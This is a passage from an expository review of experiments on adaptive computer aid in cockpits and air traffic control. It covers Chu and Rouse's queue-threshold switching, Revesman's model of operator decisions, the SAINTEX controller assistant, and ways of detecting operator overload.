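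| Pilot | Low | None | 23.62 | 20.13 |
| Pilot | Low | Fixed | 17.17 | 17.56 |
| Pilot | High | None | 27.81 | 32.87 |
| Pilot | High | Fixed | 19.19 | 19.58 |
| Autopilot that may fail | Low | None | 14.25 | 12.00 |
| Autopilot that may fail | Low | Fixed | 12.84 | 11.13 |
| Autopilot that may fail | Low | Adaptive | 10.68 | 10.25 |
| Autopilot that may fail | High | None | 19.03 | 17.47 |
| Autopilot that may fail | High | Fixed | 15.52 | 13.66 |
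| Autopilot that may fail | High | Adaptive | 13.25 | 12.32 |

Control mode, arrival rate and computer aid all had statistically significant effects on waiting time. The computer helped most when the participant flew by hand, cutting the average waiting time by 31 per cent at the high arrival rate and 27 per cent at the low rate. With a perfect autopilot, it cut the average by 17 per cent at the high rate and made practically no difference at the low rate.

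The computer was hardly ever on at the low rate, so the missing benefit there does not show that a computer is useless to a pilot with time to spare. With a threshold of three, it started only when a fourth fault arrived. By the rough calculation above, a pilot without help would have four or more faults only 2 per cent of the time at the low rate, and 16 per cent at the high rate. The benefit grew with the workload at least partly because the switching rule turned the computer on more often. A computer that was always on might have shortened the delay at the low rate too, since two faults would often be present at once and the participant could repair only one at a time.

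The computer reduced the spread of the delays even more than it reduced their average. At the high rate, the standard deviation fell from 28.64 to 12.17 seconds in manual flight. On autopilot it fell from 14.21 to 7.43 seconds, about half, while the average fell by only a sixth. One would expect this from a backup that steps in only when several faults have built up, because it leaves routine faults alone and prevents the longest delays. If a fault does more damage the longer it lasts, the averages understate the computer's benefit.

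The autopilot shortened the delays more than the computer did, although it handled none of the faults. At the high rate, participants without computer aid took 27.81 seconds per fault when they flew by hand and 15.79 when the autopilot flew. Those who flew by hand with the computer's help took 19.19. The difference between the two aids was larger at the low rate, where participants took 9.71 seconds with the autopilot alone and 17.17 with the computer alone. These figures suggest that a designer who can hand over either the flying or some of the checklists would do better to hand over the flying. That option is gone when the autopilot malfunctions, which is why Chu and Rouse were particularly interested in helping with the faults at that moment.

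### Did adaptation help, or just more aid?

The two switching policies can be compared only in the runs with an unreliable autopilot. At the high arrival rate, the average delay was 19.03 seconds without the computer, 15.52 with a fixed threshold of three and 13.25 with an adaptive threshold that dropped to one during manual flight. At the low rate, the corresponding delays were 14.25, 12.84 and 10.68 seconds. The adaptive policy thus cut the delay by roughly two seconds more than the fixed policy at either rate, and the difference between the policies was statistically significant.

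The average drop of about two seconds understates the adaptive policy's effect while it was active. The average covers all the faults in a run, but Chu and Rouse note that the policy was in effect for only a small part of each run, since participants flew by hand only between a malfunction and the return to course. If a quarter of the faults occurred during manual flight and the rest were unaffected, the delays for that quarter must have dropped by about nine seconds. Part of the gain may have come after the autopilot resumed, because the computer stayed on until it and the participant had cleared the backlog.

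But a lower threshold means more help. In the adaptive runs, the computer started earlier during malfunctions and never started later than under the fixed policy, so faults would have waited less even if the extra help had come at random moments. To show that the timing mattered, Chu and Rouse would have needed another condition that gave the same amount of help at different times. A constant threshold of two, for example, might have started the computer about as often overall as the adaptive policy did.

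They also did not test a constant threshold of one with the unreliable autopilot. That policy would have given the pilot as much help as the adaptive policy during malfunctions and more help the rest of the time. In the previous section's worked example, the delay fell with every step down in the threshold, and there is little reason to expect otherwise in this cockpit, where the computer made no errors. A constant threshold of one would therefore probably have matched or beaten the adaptive policy on waiting time. Returning to a threshold of three after a malfunction has to be justified by something other than delay, such as the pilot's alertness or the annoyance of frequent interventions.

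A threshold of one is also close to having no threshold, because the computer starts as soon as a second fault arrives and leaves only a single fault to the pilot. During a malfunction even a single fault may have to wait while the pilot steers, so the computer is not quite always on, but it is closer to that than to a backup that waits for a fourth fault. Chu and Rouse found that a computer that was almost always on did better than one that started later during the busiest minutes of the run. This is a good reason to set a low threshold during an autopilot failure. It provides little evidence about whether the computer should switch off afterwards, and it cannot show that switched aid is better than constant aid, because no run had a computer that was always on.

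The adaptive and fixed policies also differed in their inputs. Both used the number of waiting faults, but only the adaptive policy factored in whether the pilot was flying. This makes sense because Walden and Rouse found that flying itself lengthens the delays, and a count of faults would reflect the extra load only after the backlog had grown. The adaptive policy's advantage therefore hints that queue length alone may be a poor trigger, but the extra help could have produced the same advantage.

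### How well the model predicted the delays

The observed averages were close to the predictions. With a perfect autopilot, the model was off by at most 7 per cent, but its errors reached 18 per cent when the participant had to fly. In the malfunction runs, it predicted shorter delays in all six conditions than Chu and Rouse observed.

Chu and Rouse did not adjust the model to fit these results, which makes the agreement more impressive. But they measured the pilot's speed in the same experiment, so the model predicted the participants' delays from their own working speed, which is easier than predicting how new people would perform in a new cockpit.

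The weakest part of the model is its description of flying as a stream of small corrections that interrupt whatever the pilot is doing. Chu and Rouse estimated the corrections from the participants' use of the ailerons, the surfaces on the wings that make an aircraft roll. In manual flight, a correction was needed every 10 seconds on average and took about 2 seconds, so flying took up roughly a fifth of the pilot's time. For the malfunction runs, they used a correction every 6 seconds that took about 3 seconds, or nearly half the pilot's time. They regarded these values as a first approximation and expected better estimates to make the model more accurate in the manual and malfunction runs. Real flying probably doesn't divide so neatly into interruptions. A pilot lining up with a course may put off the next correction to finish a checklist, or ignore the dials until the aircraft is steady.

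The model was less accurate at predicting how much time the computer would save than at predicting the delay itself, although the saving matters more in deciding whether a computer is worth having. In manual flight at the high arrival rate, it predicted a saving of 13.3 seconds per fault, but the actual saving was 8.6. In manual flight at the low rate, it predicted 2.6 seconds and the actual saving was 6.5. On autopilot at the high rate, it predicted 0.9 seconds and the actual saving was 2.6. The model correctly predicted that the computer would help most in manual flight with many faults, but it exaggerated how much the benefit depended on the arrival rate. A designer relying on it would have undervalued the computer for a pilot who flies by hand with few faults.

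The thresholds come from the same model, so if its estimate of how busy flying keeps the pilot is wrong, its threshold for holding him at 70 per cent occupancy will also be wrong. Chu and Rouse (1979) later described the model as able to predict both waiting time and occupancy. Predicting occupancy is the more important test here because the rule has an occupancy target.

### Flying and effort

The computer's help with the faults left people fewer checklists to deal with, but they did not fly more accurately. Chu and Rouse measured how far the aircraft strayed from its course and how steeply it rolled. Only the control mode affected either measure, and neither changed consistently with the computer's help or the number of faults.

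Chu and Rouse explain the difference by priority. Flying interrupts the checklists, so making flying easier also leaves more time for faults, but help with the faults does not improve the flying. The participants had been told in the manual runs that flying came first, and they seem to have protected it even when faults were piling up. That instruction may have produced the difference. Pilots who set their own priorities might neglect the course to deal with an engine fault, and a computer that handled the fault would then improve their flying as well.

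Course error was lower in the malfunction runs than in manual flight, even though participants moved the controls more sharply to get back on course. Chu and Rouse suggest that a malfunction made participants concentrate harder on flying, which would help explain why the faults needed a quicker backup during malfunctions.

After each run, the participants rated how much effort the tasks had taken. They reported more effort when they had to fly, when faults came more often and when the computer was not available, and all three effects were statistically significant. Changing from the fixed to the adaptive policy shortened the delays but did not significantly change the ratings. Chu and Rouse thought that the lower threshold was in use too rarely to affect a rating of the whole run, and that participants who were struggling to restore the autopilot did not notice the extra help. A rating taken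 immediately after each malfunction might have been more sensitive.

All eight participants were in favour of the scheme. They found the computer easy to work with and thought it improved their performance moderately or a great deal. They valued it more when faults were frequent or the flying was demanding, and did not find it harder to work with at those times, so the flashing symbols and the four-second choice apparently did not become a burden when they were busiest. However, the participants were engineering students who had just used a computer that never failed, so they may have been easier to persuade than the pilots who had ridiculed the idea a few years earlier.

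In 1979, Chu and Rouse reported that server occupancy, the fraction of time a participant spent either flying or working on a fault, correlated highly with participants' own ratings of effort. This correlation lends some support to the researchers' use of a 70 per cent occupancy target as a stand-in for workload.

The correlation does not show that 70 per cent is the right level, and the experiment was almost certain to produce some correlation. Chu and Rouse deliberately made some runs much busier than others, by adding flying or doubling the rate of faults, which was bound to raise both occupancy and effort. A stricter test would compare runs with the same tasks to see whether busier participants found the work more demanding, or whether a participant found his busier minutes more demanding. A computer that has to decide from one moment to the next depends on that relationship.

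A count of faults switched the computer on, and that count leaves out flying, which occupancy includes. The correlation is therefore evidence that occupancy indicates workload, but only indirect evidence that queue length does.

### The alertness argument went untested

Because the computer made no errors, Chu and Rouse's remaining reason for switching it off was to keep the pilot alert. The experiment could have tested, on a small scale, whether too much help makes a pilot inattentive. The planned measures included false alarms, incorrect checklist actions, and the time participants needed to detect an autopilot failure and get back on course. If too much help does make a pilot inattentive, he should take longer to notice that the aircraft is drifting when the computer is available than when it is not.

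The conference paper lists these measures but reports no results for them. Chu's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Allocation of Decision Making Responsibility Between Human and Computer* (1978), contains further analyses of performance. Each run lasted less than twenty minutes, with several faults a minute at the low rate and a failure every few minutes on the unreliable autopilot, so nobody could become as bored as a pilot on a long, uneventful flight. Even good data from these runs could not have shown a benefit of switching that depends on long quiet periods, or the harm from a computer that takes over too much.

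### A perfect computer and student pilots

Because the computer made no errors, participants had no reason to check its work and could ignore what it did without consequences. Their right to override it therefore required almost no effort from them.

In 1976, Rouse and colleagues planned a first experiment on computer aid that would also examine whether pilots could detect when the aid began to perform worse. Chu and Rouse left this out of their design and made the autopilot unreliable instead. Pilots could see an autopilot failure because the aircraft drifted, but a computer's mistake on a checklist would be much harder to catch. The delays in the experiment are best read as what a fully reliable computer can achieve.

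The artificial task probably matters in two ways. First, finding a zero at each level of a checklist takes a few seconds and little knowledge, so a participant could hand a fault to the computer and forget about it. A pilot who hands over a fuel problem still needs to know afterwards how much fuel is left and in which tanks. Second, the faults were independent and equally important, so it never mattered much which one the computer took. In a real emergency, the pilot might care strongly which problem the computer takes, and four seconds might be too short to act on that preference.

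Professional pilots would have flown better, and if flying took less of their time, they would have left a smaller backlog for the computer to clear. They would also have had habits from real aircraft, such as watching the instruments in a fixed order or confirming the cause of a problem before acting, which could have made them less receptive to a computer that acts unasked. Chu and Rouse planned to repeat the study in an aircraft simulator with regular pilots. Fourteen years later, Parasuraman and colleagues still found little empirical work on whether pilots could use adaptive aids efficiently in the cockpit. They wrote that the available design guidelines rested mostly on "armchair" analysis and on opinions formed with earlier kinds of automation.

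## Experiments on duplicated work and on who orders the handover

When a pilot and a computer can both repair the same faults, they may both start on one fault, which wastes effort and, as with the fuel tanks, can do harm. Each may also leave a fault to the other, and it may then wait indefinitely. Static allocation avoids both problems by assigning each task to either the pilot or the computer.

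Chu and Rouse's computer could detect which checklist the pilot had open but not which fault he would turn to next, and it relied on a four-second warning to prevent clashes. Dropping the shared priorities would not prevent every clash. If three faults are waiting and the computer chooses one at random at the same moment as the pilot, they will pick the same one a third of the time. Feedback about each other's plans made conflicts rarer in Rouse's simulations, but a person or a system has to provide that feedback.

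The pilot could announce each choice, but this takes time and adds the most delay when the pilot most needs help. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds per fault and still receives 4.8 faults a minute after the computer has taken its share. By the single-server formula, the average delay is 50 seconds. If each announcement takes two seconds, the operator can complete only five faults a minute instead of six, and the average delay rises to five minutes. At half that load, the announcements add only about six seconds.

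### A computer that predicts the person's next action

Mark Revesman, an industrial engineer, proposed that the computer predict what the person will do and then do something else. His 1983 thesis, *Validation and application of a model of human decision making*, develops a two-stage model.

The first stage estimates, for each task, the probability that the person has noticed that it needs attention. It uses discriminant analysis, a statistical method that sorts cases into groups by their measured features. The second stage uses dynamic programming to work out the person's best next action. This method accounts for how each action affects later choices, so it may favour a quick repair now if that leaves time for a longer one later.

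Revesman tested the model in a simulated sheet-metal plant, where participants watched for machine failures. Suppose three machines have stopped, and the person has almost certainly noticed the first two but probably not the third, which is the most expensive to leave idle. A computer that treated all three failures as noticed would predict that he would go to the third machine and would leave it to him, so nobody would repair it. The model's first stage estimates what he has noticed, so the computer predicts that he will choose one of the other two and takes the third itself. This estimate therefore helps to prevent neglected tasks as well as duplicated ones.

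The first stage correctly predicted over 80 per cent of participants' actions, and the whole model nearly 85 per cent. Greenstein and Revesman (1986), in *Development and Validation of a Mathematical Model of Human Decisionmaking*, also reported over 80 per cent across a range of situations. Most of the model's accuracy therefore seems to come from knowing what the person has noticed. However, Revesman validated the two stages in separate experiments, so the second stage may not be the only reason for the small difference in accuracy.

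These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how well a simple guess would do. If only one machine is usually down, almost any model can predict where the operator will go. The second stage also calculates what the operator should do, so it can predict his actions only if he chooses well, and a tired or hurried operator may not.

In a third experiment, the computer worked alongside the participants. Performance was significantly better when the computer used the model to predict their actions than when it ignored the model. This is good evidence that a computer should take the person's likely actions into account. It does not show that prediction is better than dialogue, because Revesman compared using the model only with having no coordination.

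### Prediction or dialogue?

Greenstein and Revesman (1986) simulated both methods in *Two Simulation Studies Investigating Means of Human-Computer Communication for Dynamic Task Allocation*. The value of dialogue depended on how long the person took to tell the computer about each plan. The value of prediction depended on the model's accuracy and how the computer used the model. To their surprise, even a modestly accurate model could improve performance.

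A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that n faults are waiting, the model predicts the person's choice correctly with probability a, and the computer picks at random from the faults that the model does not predict. The two can clash only if the prediction is wrong, and then only one time in n − 1. The probability of a clash is therefore

(1 − a) / (n − 1),

compared with 1/n if the computer chooses at random from all the faults. With three faults waiting, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time reduces clashes from 33 per cent to 10 per cent. A model that is right half the time reduces them to 25 per cent. Any model that does better than chance helps.

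Avoiding clashes is not enough, because a computer that did nothing whenever it was unsure would never duplicate the person's work but would give little help. If the person is still busy with something else, it may also be better for the computer to take the fault that the person would have chosen next.

Greenstein, Arnaut and Revesman (1986), in *An Empirical Comparison of Model-Based and Explicit Communication*, extended the comparison from simulation to experiment. Inagaki (2003), in the survey chapter *Adaptive Automation*, writes that dialogue makes understanding between person and computer more precise and improves awareness of the situation, but can increase workload. Prediction need not add work, but it may surprise the operator if the model fits that person badly or does not keep up as the person's behaviour changes. A designer could combine the two methods, using prediction for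 routine choices and having the computer ask only when a clash would do serious damage.

### Who should call for help?

Good coordination still leaves open who should order the handover, a question Nancy Morris and William Rouse studied in the 1980s. In *Adaptive Aiding for Symbiotic Human-Computer Control*, Morris, Rouse and Frey describe a laboratory task in which people look for targets while doing a tracking task. They chose target spotting because people and computers can both help recognise patterns, and used the tracking task to vary how much other work the person had.

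*Studies of dynamic task allocation in an aerial search environment* (Morris, Rouse and Ward, 1988) reported two experiments in which a computer could take over identifying targets. They compared no aid, aid that the participant switched on, and aid that the system switched on according to models of human performance. Overall performance was better with the aid available and best when the system decided when to switch it on, but participants preferred to decide for themselves.

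When participants controlled the aid, they also did better on the work they still did unaided. The system-ordered aid did not have this effect. Perhaps people concentrate better when they know they can call for help. They may also have handed over the hard stretches and kept the easy ones, which would raise their unaided scores even if their skill and attention stayed the same.

Morris and colleagues also found that the need for aid depended on earlier as well as current task conditions. A person who has just had a busy period may need help even if the current load looks moderate. The person may notice this need, but an automatic switch based only on current conditions will miss it.

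*Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) describes an experiment for the US Army that gave the computer a different kind of authority. Inexperienced participants were asked to identify approaching aircraft in a simulation as friendly or hostile, using five cues that gave partial information. The computer used only four of the cues. Participants had to learn the meaning of the fifth, which gave them information the computer lacked.

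Chinnis and his co-workers compared four arrangements. In the first, participants identified every aircraft themselves, and in the second, the computer did so without them. In the third, an override condition, the computer decided and participants could reverse any of its decisions. In the fourth, a screening condition, the computer directed participants' attention to the aircraft whose cues conflicted most.

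At low loads, every arrangement that involved a person did better than the computer alone. At high loads, only screening kept the full benefit of human involvement. A right to override is less useful to a busy person, who must first find the decisions that need correcting. Designs that rely on a veto may therefore miss important errors when there are many decisions to check. Chinnis and colleagues regarded their results as preliminary because the study was small. They also tested who should direct human attention, not who should switch on a backup.

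### Air traffic controllers and an automatic assistant

Researchers at the University of Valenciennes studied the same question with professional air traffic controllers. In French airspace, two controllers manage each sector. The radar controller watches the traffic, talks to pilots and resolves conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close. The planning controller coordinates with neighbouring sectors and tries to keep the radar controller's workload manageable.

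Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation between Humans and Machines*, describe SAINTEX, an assistant that could resolve only simple conflicts between two aircraft in level flight. It turned one aircraft aside and later put it back on course. They found Greenstein and Revesman's idea of predicting the operator's actions attractive but hardly feasible at the time, because human decisions are difficult to model. Instead, they assigned each conflict to either the controller or SAINTEX. A part of the system called the task allocator kept both informed of these assignments so that they would not give contradictory orders.

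The Valenciennes group had already tried system-ordered allocation in a laboratory, where a person and a computer corrected disturbances in a simulated industrial process. The allocator searched for the division of work with the best performance that kept the person's workload between a minimum and a maximum. Performance was close to the best possible, and workload stayed well regulated. The design is unusual in setting a minimum, which means it returns work to a person who has too little to do.

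In the first air traffic experiment, nine qualified controllers worked in a simulated sector under three conditions: no assistant, person-ordered handover, and system-ordered handover. The traffic was heavy enough to overload them, with 40 to 50 aircraft an hour and about 20 conflicts.

Under person-ordered handover, every conflict was initially assigned to the controller. A colour marked those that SAINTEX could solve, and the screen showed SAINTEX's proposed order and the deadline for giving it. The controller could pass a conflict to SAINTEX and take it back. Under system-ordered handover, the computer estimated the demands of the controller's tasks. When they exceeded a maximum, it gave SAINTEX the solvable conflict with the nearest deadline. The controller could not change this decision.

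Eight of the nine controllers rated the run without help as the most demanding on the Task Load Index, a questionnaire that combines several ratings of effort and strain. Of these eight, four reported the lowest workload when the system ordered the handover and four when they ordered it themselves. The ratings therefore support having an assistant but do not favour either way of calling on it.

Performance was also better with the assistant. The researchers measured safety by the number of near misses per conflict and economy by the fuel the aircraft burned relative to the theoretical amount. System-ordered handover seemed to give the best safety results, but the controllers disliked it because they could do nothing when SAINTEX's solution was not the best.

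The safety advantage may come from the amount of help rather than who ordered it. Lemoine and colleagues found that safety improved as SAINTEX received a larger share of the conflicts. If the automatic allocator handed over more conflicts than the controllers did, a controller who used SAINTEX more freely might have done just as well. Chu and Rouse's comparison of their two switching policies has the same weakness.

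Traffic and practice may also have affected the results. Each controller met a different traffic scenario in each condition, and the account of the experiment does not describe rotating the scenarios between conditions, so one condition may have had easier traffic. On the other hand, the controllers used person-ordered handover in their two-hour training session, which should have favoured that condition.

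The automatic allocator also reacted too late. A controller with time to spare might take on a conflict that SAINTEX could have solved. If a harder conflict then appeared that only the controller could solve, he became overloaded. The allocator could not give the first conflict to SAINTEX because the controller was already working on it. An allocator that responds only to the present load will make this mistake whenever some tasks need a human and others do not. It should sometimes hand over easy work before the person is busy, so that he has time for hard work that is about to arrive.

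### Leaving the handover to a colleague

Person-ordered handover had a different drawback. The radar controller had to predict his own workload and decide what to hand over, which is normally the planning controller's job. In the next experiment, Lemoine and colleagues therefore moved the decision to the planning controller.

They also added a program, PLAF, that forecast about thirty minutes of traffic. It described each task by its earliest start time, its deadline, its duration and whether SAINTEX could do it. It then looked for sets of tasks that one person could not finish on time without doing two at once. For example, if two conflicts each need three minutes of attention and both must be resolved between 10:00 and 10:05, one person would need six minutes to handle them in turn but has only five. If SAINTEX can solve at least one of them, the program can assign that conflict to SAINTEX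 before the overload begins.

Three pairs of qualified controllers took part over three weeks at a control centre in eastern France. They worked under three conditions: without assistance, with the planning controller assigning conflicts, and with PLAF assigning conflicts but the planning controller able to change the assignments. The researchers rotated the conditions and traffic scenarios among the pairs, and the two controllers in each pair exchanged roles. About sixty aircraft an hour crossed a large sector that combined nine real ones.

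All the radar controllers preferred the planning controller to make the assignments, because a planning controller has more information, has it earlier and perhaps has more time. They handed about a third of the traffic to SAINTEX, though they kept checking its work. They also respected their colleague's decisions and left the assigned conflicts alone. Controllers were willing to let somebody else order the handover if they trusted that person's judgement and the decision could be changed. Their earlier complaints were therefore probably about a machine making a fixed decision, rather than about losing the decision itself.

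However, the reported results come from questionnaires with only six people and include no comparison of safety under the three conditions. The controllers also had reservations about SAINTEX, which ignored weather, military zones and the behaviour of pilots. They thought it would be useless in real traffic, which was then so light that handing over conflicts would have left them with too little to do. They wanted to be able to change when it gave orders or how it solved a conflict.

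Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009) review these experiments in *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*. They conclude that the assistance seemed to reduce workload and helped controllers plan ahead instead of reacting to events, but that controllers wanted to take conflicts back because they had limited trust in SAINTEX. SAINTEX could also hinder a controller by solving a conflict between two aircraft when the controller saw a third as part of the same problem.

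Their next project, AMANDA, therefore replaced the handover of whole tasks with delegation. The controller chooses the strategy, and the computer works out the details and carries them out. A shared display shows both controllers and the computer which conflicts exist and the plans for solving them. This should reduce duplicated work without a separate dialogue about each task, if people keep the display up to date. But because the controller must choose the strategy, delegation saves less mental work than a complete handover.

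### The argument over authority

One reason to let the system order the handover is that a busy operator may have no time to ask for help. Rouse also argued in 1988, in a passage Inagaki quotes, that an operator with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. Opponents hold that a human operator should always have final authority over automation, a principle called human-centred automation. A practical concern is that a computer that can take over unasked may do so wrongly, so the operator has to keep watching it.

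Inagaki reports that Hancock, Arthur and Caird found in 1991 that participants managed resources more efficiently when they could decide whether to automate a separate tracking task. In 1993, Hilburn and colleagues compared a system that asked for approval with one that acted unasked, and found that the second had a slight disadvantage.

Harris and colleagues reached a different result in 1994. Automation that the person ordered tended to be less beneficial when the workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly. In an earlier experiment, they found that tired participants were less likely to turn on automation even when they were supposed to use it. Tired operators are particularly poor judges of when to turn it on, though they may have been able to judge this well an hour earlier.

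System-ordered handover appears to produce better performance than operator-ordered handover when the load is high or rises suddenly, but not in general. The results of Morris and colleagues and of the first French experiment support this, and those of Harris and colleagues suggest why. But the advantage may again come from more help rather than better timing. An experimenter could test this by recording how much help each participant ordered and then providing the same amount at times chosen by the system.

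The evidence on preference is more consistent. People want to be able to refuse or reverse a handover, even when they perform better without that option. This matters for design because operators who distrust an aid may turn it off or spend their time checking it.

Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy report, suggests avoiding some of the conflict by automating the tasks that pilots find harder or less rewarding. Morrison reasons that pilots are already inclined to neglect these tasks, so their consent will be implicit. This guideline comes from experiments on how people divide their attention among tasks, and its effect on acceptance still needs to be tested. It could also leave pilots out of practice at the tasks that are hardest to resume.

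The operator and the computer can share authority. On a widely used ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, a computer at level 5 acts only if the person approves. At level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, as Chu and Rouse's computer did, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated these three levels for an emergency procedure in a nuclear power plant. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, but level 7 placed the least mental load on the operator, who did not have to decide whether to approve or veto the action.

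Inagaki's mathematical analysis of aircraft take-offs shows how the right choice can change within seconds. When an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed, called V1, and otherwise continue. The pilot has only a second or two to recognise the alert, judge whether it is genuine and act. Inagaki calculated the expected loss from each decision, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate.

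Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that one alert in ten is false and that a computer always stops the aircraft when an alert sounds below V1. A pilot recognises every false alert but hesitates too long in one case out of twenty. The pilot should decide as long as the harm from hesitating is less than twice the harm from an unnecessary stop. A moment's hesitation does little harm at low speed, when plenty of runway is left, but just below V1 it may mean that the aircraft cannot stop before the runway ends.

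Inagaki concludes that the pilot should have authority well below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the choice depends on the circumstances. Keeping the pilot in charge throughout would require a better display, one that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of an engine-failure message that the pilot must interpret. But when Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested such improvements, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority shifted between pilot and computer. The case for overriding a pilot is strongest when there is no time to check the decision. A backlog of checklists usually leaves more time, so in a cockpit like Chu and Rouse's, the computer can start on its own and the pilot can still veto it.

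## Experiments that compare queue length with other signs of overload

Queue length is an easy trigger to measure and is closely tied to delay. Most other ways of detecting overload require something extra, such as another task for the operator, electrodes on the scalp or a theory of how people work. They are worth the trouble only if they detect overload earlier or more accurately than queue length does.

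### What a count of waiting tasks misses

Queue length responds late to overload because tasks have to pile up first. Suppose an operator who can clear six faults a minute suddenly receives nine. The queue grows by about three a minute, so it takes about 80 seconds to go from zero to four.

A lower threshold would respond sooner but would also start the computer for operators who are coping well. By the single-server formula, an operator who is busy 50 per cent of the time has two or more faults present 25 per cent of the time, and four or more only 6 per cent of the time. For an operator who is busy 90 per cent of the time, the figures are 81 and 66 per cent. A queue of four therefore distinguishes the two operators much better than a queue of two, but it takes twice as long to build up.

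The count also doesn't reflect how hard each task is. Five ten-second checklists count for more than one electrical problem that can take ten minutes. The weights in Chu and Rouse's rule can make an urgent fault count for more, and a designer could also give extra weight to types of fault that usually take longer. But often nobody knows how hard a particular fault is until somebody is working on it.

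Queue length also doesn't show whether an operator is overloaded or inattentive. Four faults may be waiting because the pilot is working as fast as he can or because he hasn't looked at the dials. An overloaded pilot needs help, but an inattentive one may need an alarm, since a computer that quietly clears the faults gives him even less reason to look.

### Sensitivity and diagnosticity

In their 1992 review, Parasuraman and colleagues set two tests for a workload measure meant to control a computer. The first is sensitivity, or whether the measure changes when workload changes, which in a cockpit must happen within seconds or minutes. The second is diagnosticity, or whether the measure shows which of the person's capacities is overloaded. A pilot with too much to read may still cope well with spoken messages. If the measure shows only that he is busy, the computer may take over the radio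 and leave him with just as much to read.

The percentages above suggest that queue length is moderately sensitive to overload. Its diagnosticity is poor because it shows which job has fallen behind but not why. The pilot's eyes, hands or memory may be fully occupied by something else.

Parasuraman and colleagues thought researchers had made good progress on sensitivity but much less on diagnosticity. According to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, workload is still the usual reason for changing the level of automation, but it is hard to make concrete.

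### The alternatives to counting

The simplest alternative is for the designer or commander to list critical events in advance, and for the computer to take over certain tasks when one of them occurs. Parasuraman and colleagues describe the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, which follows rules that a ship's commander sets for the current situation. If an enemy aircraft comes within a specified range, the system can prepare a missile and leave a person to fire it. If there is too little time for a person to act, it can run the ship's defences by itself.

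A critical event can trigger the computer to take over tasks before any backlog appears. Chu and Rouse's adaptive policy worked partly this way, since an autopilot failure lowered the threshold at once. Such rules treat every operator as overloaded by the event, so they give an excellent pilot help that he doesn't need. They also cannot cover events that nobody foresaw, and several rules together may have unforeseen effects.

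A secondary task measures an operator's workload indirectly. The operator gets an extra task of low importance, such as watching a gauge, and does worse at it when the main work takes up more attention. In 1992 the most reliable measures of workload were variations on this method. However, it adds work for somebody who may already have too much, and a visual task may miss an overload of hearing or memory.

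Measuring performance on the main task avoids this, but people can often maintain that performance by trying harder, so it declines only when they can't try any harder. They may also protect one task at the expense of another. Chu and Rouse's participants flew just as accurately when faults were piling up as when they weren't, so a computer that monitored only their flying would have missed the backlog.

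Bodily signals include heart rate, pupil size, blinking and the brain's electrical activity. A computer can record them continuously without giving the operator extra work. This is particularly useful with highly automated systems, where the operator may do so little that there is hardly any performance to measure. But a fast heartbeat can be a sign of fear or physical exertion as well as mental work.

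A model of the operator predicts overload from the tasks that are present or about to arrive. Designers can develop it in advance, and it needs no sensors. But its predictions are only as good as its theory, and a complex job may need many models. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest combining methods so that one makes up for another's weaknesses.

### A threshold that follows the operator's speed

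Rencken and Durrant-Whyte (1993) built the system closest to Chu and Rouse's idea at Oxford, for a surveillance task with the computer as a backup decision-maker. *A quantitative model for adaptive task allocation in human-computer interfaces* describes the system, which continually measures how quickly the human and the computer complete tasks and how many errors they make. From these measurements it predicts their future speeds and the rate at which tasks will arrive. Whenever a task arrives, the system estimates whether the human can finish all the current tasks before the next one comes, and turns the computer on if not.

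A simple version of this rule, using only averages, is a queue threshold that changes with the arrival rate and the operator's speed. Suppose two tasks arrive each minute and the operator completes six a minute. The next task is due in 30 seconds, in which time the operator can finish three, so the computer starts when more than three are present. If the operator slows to four a minute, because of fatigue or harder tasks, the computer starts when more than two are present. Errors also reduce the operator's effective speed. If a fifth of the operator's repairs fail and need repeating, six repairs a minute count as only 4.8.

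The moving threshold addresses two weaknesses of a plain count by allowing for differences between operators and for tasks that turn out to be hard. It may also turn the computer on very readily. If the threshold is based on averages alone, an operator who is busy more than half the time would get help whenever a second task arrived. In the earlier worked example, this was equivalent to leaving the computer on permanently. Averages are also a rough guide to what will happen next. If the times between arrivals and the completion times follow the usual exponential distribution, an operator who works three times as fast as tasks arrive has only a 42 per cent chance of finishing three before the next one comes.

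Measuring speed does not solve the problem of inattention, because a distracted operator also completes fewer tasks. Rencken and Durrant-Whyte analysed how much errors in the predictions would affect the allocation of tasks, which matters because the system relies on many estimates. Their analysis tests the calculation, but not whether the moving threshold helps people more than a fixed one. An experiment to test that would have to give the same amount of help to the group with the moving threshold and the group with the fixed one.

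### A gauge as a measure of spare attention

David Kaber and Jennifer Riley used a secondary task as a trigger in 1999. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) report in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* that the earlier work found the task sensitive to changes in workload, and they used a modified version in a larger experiment.

Forty students cleared simulated aircraft for landing before the planes collided or reached the centre of a radar screen. The students could see only a small part of the screen at a time and had to move this window to find the aircraft. They also had to press a key whenever the pointer on a gauge beside the screen strayed from the green zone into the red.

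During training, the researchers calculated each student's average score on the gauge and its standard deviation, a measure of how much the score usually varied. In the experiment, the computer began helping with the aircraft when a student's score fell more than one standard deviation below average, and stopped when it rose to one standard deviation above. The gap between these limits prevented rapid switching, as did the gap between Chu and Rouse's two thresholds.

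Ordinary variation could trigger this switch fairly often. If a student's scores vary independently from minute to minute and are normally distributed around the training average, about 16 per cent fall below the lower limit by chance. The computer would then start after about six minutes on average and run for about another six, even if the workload never changed. That is about three switches in a 20-minute trial. The training included periods with and without help, which probably widened the limits and made false starts rarer.

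Kaber and colleagues tested five groups of eight students. One group worked without help, and each of the others had help with a different part of the job: finding the aircraft, analysing information about them, deciding which to clear next, or carrying out the clearance. The study found support for adaptive help over no help. The students adapted better to help with finding aircraft and carrying out clearances than to help with analysis and decisions.

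The second finding matters for Chu and Rouse's scheme, in which the computer took over decisions as well as key-presses. Even a good trigger may help little if people cannot adapt to losing and regaining the task.

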